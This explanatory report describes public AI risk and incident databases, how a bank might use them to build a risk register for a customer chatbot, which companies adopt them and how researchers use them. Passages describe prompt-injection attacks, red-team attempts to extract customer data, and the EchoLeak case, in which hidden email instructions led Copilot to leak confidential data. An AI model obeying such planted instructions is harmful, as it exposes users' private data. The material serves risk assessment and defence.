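| Applying the model: data scientist | Do the model's terms permit this use? | Unclear for regulated financial services | Breach of terms |

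Piorkowski and colleagues would flag the risk when information about toxic content is missing, though they leave the final choice to the organisation. Other questions only collect background for the reviewers, such as who the expected users are.

The bank has to write its own conditions for risks outside IBM's five. For unequal performance, the condition might be that customers will use more than one language. The chatbot will work in English and Spanish, so the bank keeps this risk. For emotional dependence, the condition might be that people will hold long personal conversations with the chatbot. The bank doesn't expect this, so it drops the risk. Applying conditions like these, the bank cuts the list from 22 risks to eight. The questionnaire also adds a risk that was not among the 22, a possible breach of the supplier's terms.

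Piorkowski and colleagues illustrate their method with an imagined chatbot for a visitor centre and report no trial with a real organisation, so it is unclear whether staff would answer the questions accurately or whether the method would miss important risks. The questions on prompt injection would rarely rule out a risk for public chatbots, because the answer will nearly always be yes. They are more informative for internal tools, where the organisation controls who has access.

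The method finds only "potential risks" for people to review. It does not rank them, and it leaves out non-technical risks such as effects on jobs, so the bank would have to consider separately how the chatbot might affect its call-centre staff.

### Matching the planned use to past incidents

Incident databases can show the bank how similar systems have failed. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, explain that searching by the model's name or supplier fails in two ways. Incidents involving a widely used model come from many unrelated uses, so the bank might have to read about students' essays and faked photographs. The search would also miss failures of similar systems that run on other models. The Air Canada case, for example, is highly relevant to the bank, whichever company supplied the airline's model.

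Trustible, a company that sells AI governance software, instead compares what the systems are for. Its method has four steps:

1. A language model writes a short intended-use summary for each incident in AIID, phrased as someone might have described the system before it launched.
2. It writes a similar summary of the organisation's planned use, leaving out details such as data handling and review status.
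3. Software converts each summary into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. The software compares the vectors and returns the incidents whose summaries are most similar.

The bank needs the summaries because incident reports mostly describe what went wrong. Reports on the Air Canada case discuss a bereaved passenger and a tribunal, neither of which appears in the bank's plans. But a summary such as "answer customers' questions about fares and refunds" is close to the bank's plan to "answer customers' questions about accounts and fees".

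One common way to compare two vectors, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Real vectors usually have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the bank's summary becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the airline's becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both have a length of 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. The summary of an image generator from the bank's supplier might become (0, 0.6, 0.8), and its similarity to the bank's summary is only 0.36. The airline's chatbot is the better match, even if the image generator runs on the same model as the bank's chatbot.

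Kornilova and colleagues give no figures for how often the method finds the right incidents. Kornilova works for Trustible, which sponsors AIID, and her co-authors run and edit the database, so their account is not independent. The closest evidence is *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), which used cosine similarity to match new reports to existing AIID incidents. Comparing vectors worked better than comparing shared words. That task is probably easier, though, because two reports of the same event tend to share names and details. AIID's editors have used a similar tool to spot repeat submissions, according to the database's *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents*.

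Finding no match does not rule out risk, because AIID misses failures that nobody wrote about. A language model may also misstate what a system was for. The method doesn't cover uses that an organisation has not recorded, such as an employee using a chatbot to draft letters to customers.

The Air Canada case gives the bank a reason to take seriously the risk of its chatbot giving wrong answers about fees. Piorkowski and colleagues cite two similar failures, in which a support bot at the software company Cursor invented a policy and a New York City chatbot misstated the city's laws. These cases help the bank describe the possible consequences, including paying compensation, but they do not show how often its own chatbot will make such mistakes.

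### Writing and rating each risk

The bank can't tell what to do from a label such as "hallucination", so it rewrites the label as a cause, an event and a consequence. The model generates a plausible answer when it cannot find the right fee (cause), so the chatbot quotes the wrong fee (event) and the customer pays more than expected (consequence). This wording helps the bank choose controls, since some prevent the event and others limit the damage. It also deals with the mixture of entries that Eticas criticises, because "dataset bias" becomes a cause and "discriminatory outcomes" becomes part of the event or consequence.

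The bank then rates each risk from 1 to 5 on two invented scales:

| Rating | Likelihood | Severity of one event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once in ten years | Inconvenience |
| 2 | Once every few years | A customer loses up to $500 |
| 3 | A few times a year | A customer loses more than $500, or hundreds have a poor service |
| 4 | Monthly | A customer suffers serious hardship |
| 5 | Weekly or more | A major data breach, or a regulator halts the service |

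The bank needs its own data to estimate likelihood. In a pilot, staff check 10,000 conversations and find 30 in which the chatbot misstated a fee, a rate of 0.3%. At that rate, the 200,000 conversations the bank expects each month would include about 600 with a wrong fee. The bank rates likelihood at 5 and severity at 2. If each mistake costs a customer $40 on average, the total is $24,000 a month, which helps the bank decide how much to spend on preventing them.

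A rare event is harder to rate. The bank's testers try 3,000 times to make the chatbot reveal another customer's data, and never succeed. As a rule of thumb, when something has not happened in *n* independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n, with about 95% confidence, which here is 0.1%. If the bank expects 300 serious attacks a year, up to 0.3 a year might succeed, or about one every three years, so it rates likelihood at 2. This assumes that real attackers are no more skilled than the testers, so the tests should include difficult attacks as well as simple requests, as the GPT-4 results show.

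Severity thresholds also depend on the organisation. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give their worst score to a model that reveals data from its input in at least 60% of trials. They lower the threshold to 30% for data memorised in training, because the user doesn't know the model holds it. Both thresholds are far too lenient for a bank, and the researchers acknowledge that a single leak may justify a higher score in regulated industries.

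In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) try to provide ready-made scores for risk registers. They sort failures from more than 1,200 incidents into 29 groups, multiply likelihood by impact, and adjust the result for factors such as regulation and how exposed the system is. A bank could use the groups to check its own register for missing risks. But incident records don't include how much the systems were used, so they are a poor basis for estimating likelihood, however sophisticated the later calculations are.

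Past incidents are more useful for judging severity. The bank could look up the severity ratings of comparable failures in MIT's incident tracker, which uses the tool described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025). The severity ratings from MIT's expert panel are less relevant because they concern harm to society as a whole.

The bank keeps both ratings in its register. Many organisations multiply the two to get one score, which would give wrong fees (5 × 2) and a data breach (2 × 5) the same score of 10, although they call for different responses. Wrong fees are a steady cost that the bank can measure and reduce, while a single breach could end the project.

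### Choosing controls

MIT also has a database of controls. Saeri and colleagues extracted 831 controls from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025 and sorted them into four groups with 23 subcategories. The next table shows how the bank might use them.

| Group | Measures | Example from the taxonomy | Possible use by the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Power to veto deployment | A risk committee can stop the launch |
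| Technical and security | 101 | Input and output filtering | Software blocks replies that contain another customer's details |
| Operational process | 295 | Penetration testing | Testers attack the chatbot every three months |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Remediation protocols | The bank refunds customers who relied on a wrong answer |

The other 16 measures did not fit any group. One of them is training staff to understand AI, so a company that looks only in the 23 subcategories could miss an obvious control.

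Saeri and colleagues did not assess whether the measures in their taxonomy work, what they cost or how they affect one another. The number of measures in a group does not indicate their quality, because it depends on how finely each document divides its advice. Two documents, NIST's profile for generative AI and a British government paper on advanced AI, supply 373 of the 831 measures.

It can also be hard to find the right control for a given risk. Seven of the 13 documents explicitly link their measures to risks, two do so only by implication, and four do not. Most of the advice is for developers of the most capable models, and the researchers did not look for controls specific to a sector or use. Some terms are also vague, such as "red teaming", which can refer to different kinds of testing by different people, so a register should state who will test what, and how often.

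The bank's best protection against data leaks is probably ordinary banking security. If its account system releases only the logged-in customer's records, an attacker who takes control of the chatbot still cannot use it to get other customers' records. This is more reliable than instructing the model to keep data private, because prompt injection works by getting round such instructions.

The bank should test its controls before relying on them. It changes the chatbot so that fees come directly from the price list, then checks another 10,000 conversations. It finds five wrong answers, a rate of 0.05%, or about 100 a month. The number of errors has fallen by five-sixths, but the likelihood rating is still 5 because mistakes still happen every week. Recording the measured rate beside the rating shows the improvement.

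### The finished register

The bank's register has ten entries. Eight come from MIT's repository, the breach of terms comes from IBM's questions, and the bank's staff added the risk of a model update. Galdon Clavell and colleagues report that a comprehensive audit usually covers 10 to 30 of their subcategories, so ten is plausible for one chatbot with limited powers. All the ratings are invented, and they describe the risks before any controls.

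| Risk | MIT subdomain | Likelihood | Severity | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong information about fees | False information | 5 | 2 | Head of customer service |
| Disclosure of another customer's data | Loss of privacy | 2 | 5 | Head of information security |
| Fraudster with a stolen login uses the chatbot to prepare a scam | Fraud and scams | 3 | 3 | Head of fraud prevention |
| Worse answers in Spanish | Unequal performance | 4 | 3 | Chatbot product manager |
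| Customer in debt relies on the chatbot and gets no human help | Overreliance | 3 | 4 | Head of customer support |
| Offensive reply | Toxic content | 2 | 1 | Chatbot product manager |
| Chatbot confirms a card freeze that has not happened | Lack of robustness | 3 | 3 | Head of cards |
| Staff cannot explain an answer when a customer complains | Lack of transparency | 4 | 1 | Head of complaints |
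| Use breaches the supplier's terms | None | 2 | 5 | Head of legal |
| Supplier updates the model and answers get worse | None | 3 | 3 | Head of procurement |

Each owner needs the authority to change or stop the system. The next table shows two of the entries in full, again with invented details.

| Field | Wrong information about fees | Disclosure of another customer's data |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model generates a plausible answer when it cannot find the right fee | An attacker's message overrides the bank's instructions |
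| Event | The chatbot quotes the wrong fee | The chatbot reveals other customers' account details |
| Consequence | The customer overpays; the bank may owe compensation | Criminals use the details for fraud; the regulator may halt the service |
| Related incident or test | Air Canada's chatbot (AIID incident 639) | GPT-4 tests with email addresses |
| The bank's own evidence | 30 wrong answers in 10,000 conversations | No successes in 3,000 attacks |
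| Rating before controls | Likelihood 5, severity 2 | Likelihood 2, severity 5 |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of information security |
| Controls | Take fees from the price list; check a sample of answers weekly; refund affected customers | Block access to other customers' records; filter replies; test attacks every three months |
| Rating after controls | Likelihood 5, severity 1; 5 wrong answers in 10,000 | Likelihood 1, severity 5 |
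| Next review | 1 March 2027 | 1 February 2027 |

Refunds lower the severity of a wrong answer, because the customer no longer loses money. Blocking access makes a data breach less likely but no less serious if it happens.

### Reviewing the register

Some changes should trigger a review before the set date. If the supplier updates the model, the bank needs to repeat its tests, but its description of the use still holds. A new incident involving a similar system should also prompt a review, and Kornilova and colleagues recommend matching incidents continuously instead of in a single manual review. MIT's repository changes more slowly. Slattery and colleagues screen new documents twice a year, so the bank can check each new version for risks it has not considered.

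A change in what the chatbot can do requires more work. If the bank later lets it transfer money, staff should start again from the description of how the chatbot is used, because a successful attack could then empty a customer's account.

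## Which companies use them, and for what?

Few companies disclose how they build their risk registers. Most of those that publicly name a risk database as a source sell governance, risk and compliance (GRC) software or advice, and they build the database's content into products for other companies.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives five examples of how others use its work. Two match descriptions in documents from IBM and Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. The other three are a comparison of AI developers' safety frameworks, a governance toolkit called ResAI and a tracker that sorts incidents by MIT's taxonomy. The evidence for those three is MIT's one-line descriptions, and some of the users may not be companies.

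| Company | Business | What it took | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credo AI | Governance software | MIT's risk categories, as a basis for its own library | Credo AI and MIT |
| IBM | Software and consulting | MIT's two taxonomies, linked to IBM's own risk list | IBM and MIT |
| Trustible | Governance software | AIID's incidents, to match with customers' planned uses | Trustible and AIID |
| Leidos | Defence and technology contractor | Unclear | One executive, about personal use |

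The Leidos entry comes from one of six endorsements on MIT's site. In it, Geoffrey Schaefer, a vice president at Leidos, calls the repository "a key anchor" in his AI governance work. In another endorsement, Kevin Fumai, a lawyer at the software company Oracle, recommends it to organisations in general. Neither says his employer has adopted it, and MIT chose which endorsements to publish.

### Credo AI's risk library

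Credo AI's first risk library combined several sources. According to the company's product documentation, the library repeated risks, mixed broad ones with narrow ones and was hard to use. A register copied straight from MIT's spreadsheet has the same problems. In version 17.0 of its software, Credo AI replaced the library with 50 "risk scenarios" and 42 controls.

*The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) describes how the team at Credo AI built the replacement. They started from the MIT repository, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and IBM's AI Risk Atlas. Anthropic's model Claude grouped similar descriptions, and experts reviewed the groups for gaps and overlaps. The team then asked six colleagues whether the result was complete, clear and usable.

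The appendix cites the MIT repository for 29 of the 50 scenarios, more than either of the other two sources. For 12 of them it cites only MIT, including power centralisation, competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and AI welfare. MIT may also be the source of "false or misleading information", which has no citation but shares its name with an MIT subdomain. The risks that came only from MIT were therefore mostly risks to society and risks from very capable AI. Credo AI's customers will find these risks in their software, although almost none of the large companies in MIT's review publicly acknowledged power centralisation, competitive dynamics or dangerous capabilities.

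MIT's list was less useful for everyday business problems. Eisenberg and colleagues found no "operational" category in any of their sources, so they added one for problems such as fitting an AI system into existing software. They credit NIST for the scenarios about depending on outside suppliers.

The team drafted over 100 controls and merged them into 41, which each address about four scenarios on average. When they checked these against Colorado's AI Act, they found no control for one requirement, that companies disclose any discrimination their system has caused, so they added a 42nd control for responding to incidents.

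The framework doesn't estimate how much any control reduces a risk. Eisenberg and colleagues suggest that linking it to incident databases might help, but such estimates would also require data on exposure and on which companies had the control in place. They had not surveyed staff at the companies meant to use the framework, and they relied on colleagues for most of their checks.

Credo AI now has a larger framework of the same design. It connects over 100 regulations, 80 risk scenarios and over 100 controls, according to *AI Governance Intelligence, Unified and Free* (Eisenberg and Sanders, 2026). In his endorsement for MIT, Eisenberg says the repository gave Credo AI a starting point for its risk categories, and that MIT's taxonomy of controls influenced how the company organised its own.

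Eisenberg and Sanders call public sources such as MIT's "raw material" and say that the links between regulations, risks and controls exist nowhere else. This is partly a sales argument, and IBM's free software also links risks to controls, including Credo AI's.

### How IBM links one list to another

A company that has sorted its AI systems using one list of risks may not want to start again with another. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's open-source tool for this problem, Risk Atlas Nexus (now AI Atlas Nexus), which records which entries in IBM's Risk Atlas correspond to entries in other lists. Those lists include the MIT repository and Credo AI's framework, according to the tool's download page (IBM, *AI Atlas Nexus*). Galdon Clavell and colleagues report that the tool also includes the Eticas taxonomy.

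Each link has a type. An "exact" match means that two entries describe the same risk, and a "close" match means that they nearly do. A "broad" match leads to a wider entry, a "narrow" match leads to a more specific one, and a "related" match means only that the entries are connected in some way. The next table shows three entries from IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, with the type of each NIST link in brackets.

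| IBM's risk | NIST's category | MIT's subdomain | MIT's causal codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion attack: small changes to the input make a model give wrong results | Information security (broad) | 2.2, security weaknesses and attacks | Human, intentional, post-deployment |
| Impact on the environment | Environmental impacts (exact) | 6.6, environmental harm | AI, other, post-deployment |
| Toxic output | Two categories of harmful content (close) | 1.2, toxic content | AI, other, post-deployment |

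All three links between IBM's "toxic output" risk and MIT's subdomains are of the "related" type, so a company can't assume that covering IBM's risk also covers MIT's. IBM defines "toxic output" as hateful, abusive, profane or obscene content. MIT's subdomain 1.2 also includes content that encourages extremism or illegal acts, which would need separate tests.

A user can follow the links from a risk to its controls. For example, a company worried about toxic output can go from IBM's entry to Credo AI's scenario "dangerous or violent content". That scenario is linked to three controls: a content policy, a moderation system and a procedure for harmful content that gets through.

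IBM's entry has no direct link to Credo AI's "toxic content" scenario, which sounds like a better match, but the user can reach it through MIT's subdomain 1.2. The missing link does little harm here because Credo AI assigns the same controls to all its harmful-content scenarios. When two scenarios have different controls, a missing link could leave a useful control out of the results.

The tool's quality therefore depends on the links. IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* explains that contributors can write them by hand or have software suggest them. The software either compares the meanings of the risk descriptions or asks a language model whether two risks are related. IBM considers human checking essential and labels the automatic method experimental.

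IBM seems to have taken MIT's categories but not the full repository. In November 2025, IBM's tool held 556 risks from all its sources combined, far fewer than MIT's repository alone.

There is less evidence that IBM's customers use the MIT material. IBM says that many of its enterprise customers have used the Risk Atlas to think about their systems, but the Risk Atlas is IBM's own list, not MIT's. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploratory integration with one of IBM's flagship products and reports strong customer interest, but does not name the product or any customer.

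These lists also borrow from one another. Credo AI drew on MIT and IBM, and IBM's tool now includes Credo AI's scenarios. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, by Saeri and colleagues, cites Credo AI's framework as earlier work, and Credo AI later used the taxonomy of controls from that project. A company that finds the same risk in all three lists should not count this as three independent opinions that the risk matters.

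### AI developers

There is little public evidence that the leading AI developers use these databases. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) uses the MIT repository to examine OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models. The researchers matched the risks that OpenAI had prioritised for testing to the repository's 24 subdomains. They chose the repository partly because it seemed credible to people working in AI safety. They were outsiders, so their choice does not show that OpenAI consulted the repository when it wrote the policy.

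*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the third draft of the EU's Code with safety frameworks, model cards and other documents from over a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the safety measures, it finds relevant passages from at least five companies. This does not establish that any of the companies consults an incident database, since the final Code lets signatories gather outside information in other ways.

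None of the six people who endorse the repository on MIT's site works for one of these three developers. This is only weak evidence that the developers don't use it, because their staff could consult the free website without telling anyone. A safety framework or system card that named a database and explained what the developer took from it would be much better evidence of use. Thompson lists AI developers' efforts to reduce risk as a gap in MIT's own research, which had not yet covered the leading developers.

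### Companies that deploy AI

Banks, insurers and hospitals have good reason to look up how other organisations' AI systems have failed. McGregor, the founder of AIID, says in *Funding the AIID* (2026) that central banks and corporations rely on the database, but does not name any. Staff at financial firms told Mengesha and colleagues that their compliance teams relied on informally shared news links, which suggests that these teams do not yet use AIID routinely.

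The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, described AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023. This seems to conflict with MIT's review, in which about a third of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk.

But MIT's sample was global, and the researchers looked only for the 24 risks in their taxonomy. A company that warned that competitors might adopt AI faster would be naming an AI risk, but not one of the 24. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that US companies mainly raise legal and competitive concerns about AI in their annual filings.

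Neither study shows where the companies got their lists of risks. In MIT's review, the researchers applied the taxonomy to the companies' documents, so a match does not mean the company had seen the repository. The researchers reached 173 of the companies by email and invited each to point out errors or send missing documents, but only 16 replied.

### Why registers stay private

A risk register lists a company's weaknesses. If a bank published its security test results and the risk that its chatbot might reveal account details, this information would help attackers choose their methods. A customer who lost money could also use the register to argue that the bank knew about the danger. Kornilova and colleagues give competitive, legal and security reasons for companies to keep records of their AI uses confidential. Galdon Clavell and colleagues report that specialist audit firms also keep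 their risk lists and methods to themselves.

The law rarely forces companies to publish this information. Saeri and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act requires companies to give certain notices to individuals and technical documents to regulators, but not to report publicly on the AI risks they face. Outside the EU, most companies also have no common standard for what to disclose or where.

The databases' licences don't help identify private users either. MIT publishes most of its work under a Creative Commons licence that requires users to credit the source when they share the material. A bank that copies entries into an internal register shares nothing with the public, so it doesn't have to credit MIT.

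The public evidence probably overrepresents software vendors. They publish their methods to attract customers, and a university's name makes a product look more credible. Companies that deploy AI have little to gain from naming their sources, so the short list of known users is a minimum. Some may use MIT's categories unknowingly because they bought software that includes them. But a vendor's customers may ignore most of the risks in its library, so the number of customers would not measure use.

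Thompson proposes asking organisations what they do internally, and such a survey could fill part of this gap. The answers would be more useful if companies also said which databases they had consulted and which entries in their registers came from those databases.

Saeri and colleagues propose that companies report on a standard set of AI risks and the measures they take against each. They point to climate reporting as a precedent. After Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. But AI risks are harder to measure than emissions, so companies might find it easier to comply by making vague statements.

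### Who pays for the databases

Vendors that build products on a free database depend on someone else to maintain it. In November 2025, AIID sent out enough data for nearly 80,000 downloads of the complete database, and in December its traffic exceeded what its servers could handle for free. In January 2026, McGregor announced that AIID's costs were rising and asked the GRC industry for sponsorship.

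AIID offered a one-year sponsorship trial to a limited number of AI safety and compliance organisations, led by Trustible. Sponsors would get "direct input into the development of the database" and early, guaranteed access to its data, and could use the partnership in their marketing. The money would pay for adding and labelling incidents, hosting, maintaining the software, improving how editors record incidents, and new projects such as databases for particular types of incident.

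GRC companies are a natural source of funding for AIID because incidents help them sell their products. McGregor notes that a Google search for AIID's web address brought up a full page of adverts from companies, and he invites those companies to sponsor the database directly. He also argues that charitable foundations are poorly suited to fund maintenance. Stable funding matters to everyone who uses AIID because a database soon loses its value if nobody maintains it.

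Sponsorship also creates conflicts of interest. A company that sells protection against AI failures benefits if failures look common, so it might favour a broader definition of an incident. If one of its customers appears in a record as the alleged deployer, the sponsor might want milder wording. It could also push for categories that suit its own product. There is no evidence that a sponsor has done any of these things.

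Another problem is that early access could let a sponsor warn its customers about a new type of failure before a hospital or small firm that relies on the free version hears of it. The announcement does not specify how early sponsors would get access. A delay of a few hours for the public would hardly matter, but one of several weeks would make the public database noticeably less useful.

AIID's stated safeguards are narrow. It does not accept paid blog articles, and when it published an article about Trustible's matching method, it disclosed that Trustible was a sponsor but had not paid for the article. The article still gave the company favourable publicity, and the policy does not cover decisions about incidents, categories or access to data. AIID's published editorial rules give some protection because outsiders can check a record against the rules and its sources, but it is much harder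 to notice an incident that the editors left out.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded MIT's review of 200 companies and commented on its design, and some of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's funders are among the companies studied. Saeri and colleagues state that no funder influenced how they collected, analysed or reported the data. They have published the data and code so others can check the results. The bank's support shows that it is interested in the subject, but not that its staff use the repository.

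Sponsorship is probably better for AIID's users than charging for access, which would shut out many researchers and small companies. AIID could manage the conflicts of interest more easily if it published what each sponsor pays and asks for, kept sponsors out of decisions about individual incidents, and released new records to sponsors and the public at the same time.

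## What have researchers done with them?

Researchers publish their methods, so their use of public AI risk databases is easier to trace than companies' is. Some treat incident records as a sample of real events. Others compare databases to find what each one misses, or build tools from their contents.

In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) introduced AIID as a way to stop companies from repeating known mistakes.

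### Who responds when AI causes harm?

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) argue in *From Incidents to Insights* that AIID has fallen short of this aim because news reports rarely contain enough technical detail for developers to learn from. They instead studied what companies, victims and lawmakers did after an incident, using a copy of the database from 10 March 2025 that had 962 incidents and 4,743 reports.

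The researchers first coded whom each incident had harmed. Two of them read the descriptions and tags, developed eight categories as they went, and checked each other's labels. The categories included "users", who had chosen to use the AI system, and "the public", who were harmed during activities they could not avoid, such as walking down a street. An incident could have several labels. The public appeared in 39% of incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%. The researchers also recorded whether AIID named a developer and a deployer, and whether these were the same organisation.

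Richards and colleagues then studied how companies responded to incidents. In 2023, AIID's editors had begun tagging reports that contained an official response from the developer or deployer. The researchers found 163 tagged reports across 48 incidents and read all 638 reports on those incidents. Only five of the 163 met AIID's own definition of a response. Most of the others contained reactions from people such as victims and legislators, or comments that a journalist or regulator had obtained from the company. In the five official responses, companies promised to improve but did not explain what they would do differently.

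Incidents with an identifiable company behind them were less likely to have a tagged response. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. The developer and deployer were both unknown in 9.4% of all incidents and 29% of those with responses. That is roughly 16 of 430 incidents in the first group and 14 of 90 in the second.

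Most of the incidents with unknown parties involved deepfakes. In one, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates. Parents organised meetings, the police opened an investigation, and one victim and her mother lobbied for new laws in Washington. AIID has 21 tagged responses to this incident.

Cases in which nobody knows who made a deepfake are weak evidence of whether offenders answer for the harm they cause. An unknown maker cannot respond officially, so the tagged reports must record what other people did. The reports are better evidence that anonymous deepfakes lead to public demands for action. The editors also introduced the tags while deepfakes were becoming more common, which may matter.

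Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that companies respond more fully to organisations than to individuals. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay sent racist messages to users, but opened a formal inquiry within a month when a later incident harmed an organisation. With so few responses to compare, other differences between the cases could explain the contrast. The researchers were also struck to find only one response among the typical cases in which government systems had harmed the public, even though some of these involved wrongful arrests.

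The data cannot show how often companies respond to AI harms in general, because AIID's reports come almost entirely from English-language media. The number of reports per incident is not a good measure of public interest either. One prolific contributor told the researchers that they stopped adding articles when they ran out of time or found nothing new in them.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) covers responses on a larger scale, using 9,705 entries from AIID, AIM and AIAAIC. About 72% come from AIM, so the paper's classification of responses mainly reflects what AIM collects. The paper also uses only the first linked article for each entry, so it misses any response that came later. Richards and colleagues studied fewer cases but could follow them for longer.

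Reporting bias matters less when researchers want a range of examples and don't need to know how common each one is. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) describes two earlier projects that used incidents this way to develop taxonomies, one of privacy risks from 321 incidents and one of system failures from 283. Such a taxonomy can still lack a category for harms that never reach the press.

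### Why incident records seldom explain causes

The shortage of technical detail is especially serious for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers and payment systems. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

- System factors, such as poor training data or a missing filter
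- Contextual factors, such as a web page containing hidden instructions
- Cognitive errors, such as treating those instructions as a request from the user

An incident can have several causes. To tell them apart, investigators need logs of what the agent received and did, documentation of the system and its recent changes, and details of the tools it used. Ezell and colleagues point out that AIID and AIM do not collect this information, because they rely on public reports and voluntary submissions.

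Ezell and colleagues' main example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public accounts whether Copilot had misidentified the instructions as the user's own or had detected that they were malicious and followed them anyway. They also could not assess how well the fix worked.

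*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) measures how much detail is missing. The researchers searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, and merged duplicates to get 487 records. For 390 of these (80%), the sources lack information on how the system's safeguards performed. None of the 487 establishes which tools the agent could use. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, which could have influenced which events they collected, but it had little reason to exaggerate gaps that make its own registry less useful.

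Without such detail, a pattern in the records can suggest a cause that isn't there. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 8% of those involving simple assistants led to actual harm, compared with 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. It would be easy to conclude that autonomy makes agents more dangerous. But the share also depends on how people found out about each event, as the full registry shows:

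| How the event came to light | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness reported to the maker or found in a product | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Most of the records on assistants describe weaknesses that researchers found before anyone was harmed. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry for this, the share of records involving actual harm was 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. The adjustment is rough because some groups contain only one or two records. Greater autonomy may still be dangerous, but these records are not enough to tell.

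Investigations can produce better evidence about causes. Richards and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Carl Macrae of the first pedestrian death caused by an autonomous vehicle. Macrae drew on regulators' published investigations to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. Few incidents in AIID have been investigated in comparable detail.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports state the exact version of the system and include logs with sensitive details removed. Developers would keep the full logs for investigators and would need to save them quickly, because companies often delete this data. When the paper appeared, Anthropic normally kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days.

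### Comparing developers' warnings with research and incidents

Databases can also serve as a yardstick for other lists of risks. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, wanted to know whether the risks that developers warn about match those in the research literature and the harms that occur in practice. They compared the following sources:

- Model cards, the documentation that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. The researchers extracted 37,401 mentions of risk, which came down to 2,863 distinct risks after they removed repeats.
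- The MIT AI Risk Repository, which then contained 967 risks.
- AIID, with 869 incidents and 4,406 reports as of January 2025.

Only 64,116 of the 461,181 model cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the standard template unchanged. GPT-4o extracted the risks from the remaining cards and sorted them into MIT's seven domains. On a sample of 50 cards, its extractions agreed with those of human readers 90% of the time.

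Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical limitations. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of their mentions but 27% of incidents, and AI system safety made up 37% of their mentions but 24% of incidents. The next table shows the other five domains.

| Domain | Developers' mentions | MIT repository | AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
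| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation. The evidence that malicious use is overlooked is much stronger for developers than for researchers. Fraud and manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents, but only 4% of developers' mentions of risk concerned malicious use of any kind. When developers did mention it, they were sometimes too vague to help. The developers of one video model warned in its model card that it "outputs realistic faces", without explaining what someone might do with them.

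For researchers, the gap is only five percentage points, and some of it may come from how the entries were classified. GPT-4o classified the incidents, whereas MIT's team had classified the repository's risks by hand. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, it assigned 32 risks to malicious use that MIT had placed elsewhere, about 3% of the total. Many of these could reasonably belong in either domain. If GPT-4o did the same with incidents, AIID's 22% would be somewhat too high.

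Socioeconomic and environmental harms show the opposite mismatch, making up 18% of the repository but only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues call academics forward-looking for studying these harms, rather than too worried about them, because the harms develop slowly and rarely make the news. They can interpret the two mismatches differently because incident records are better evidence that a harm happens than that it is rare.

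The percentages are not estimates of how common or serious each risk is. A warning copied into 100 model cards, for example, counts 100 times. The sources also cover different kinds of AI. Most models on Hugging Face are language models, while AIID includes cars and warehouse robots. Rao and colleagues add that all three sources leave out the views of users, affected communities and specialists in fields such as health care and finance.

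### Building tools from the databases

Researchers have also used incident records to train software meant to help database maintainers. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* tests software that matches new reports to existing AIID incidents, using 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from October 2024. The researchers used three-quarters of the reports to train their models and kept 475 for the final test.

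For each test report, the software ranked the existing incidents by similarity. The baseline was BM25, a standard search method that looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. The next table shows how often the correct incident was among the top three suggestions.

| Method | Correct incident in the top three |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 58.4% |
| BM25 with extra machine-written search terms | 70.4% |
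| Best vector model, titles only | 77.2% |
| Best vector model, titles and descriptions | 98.2% |

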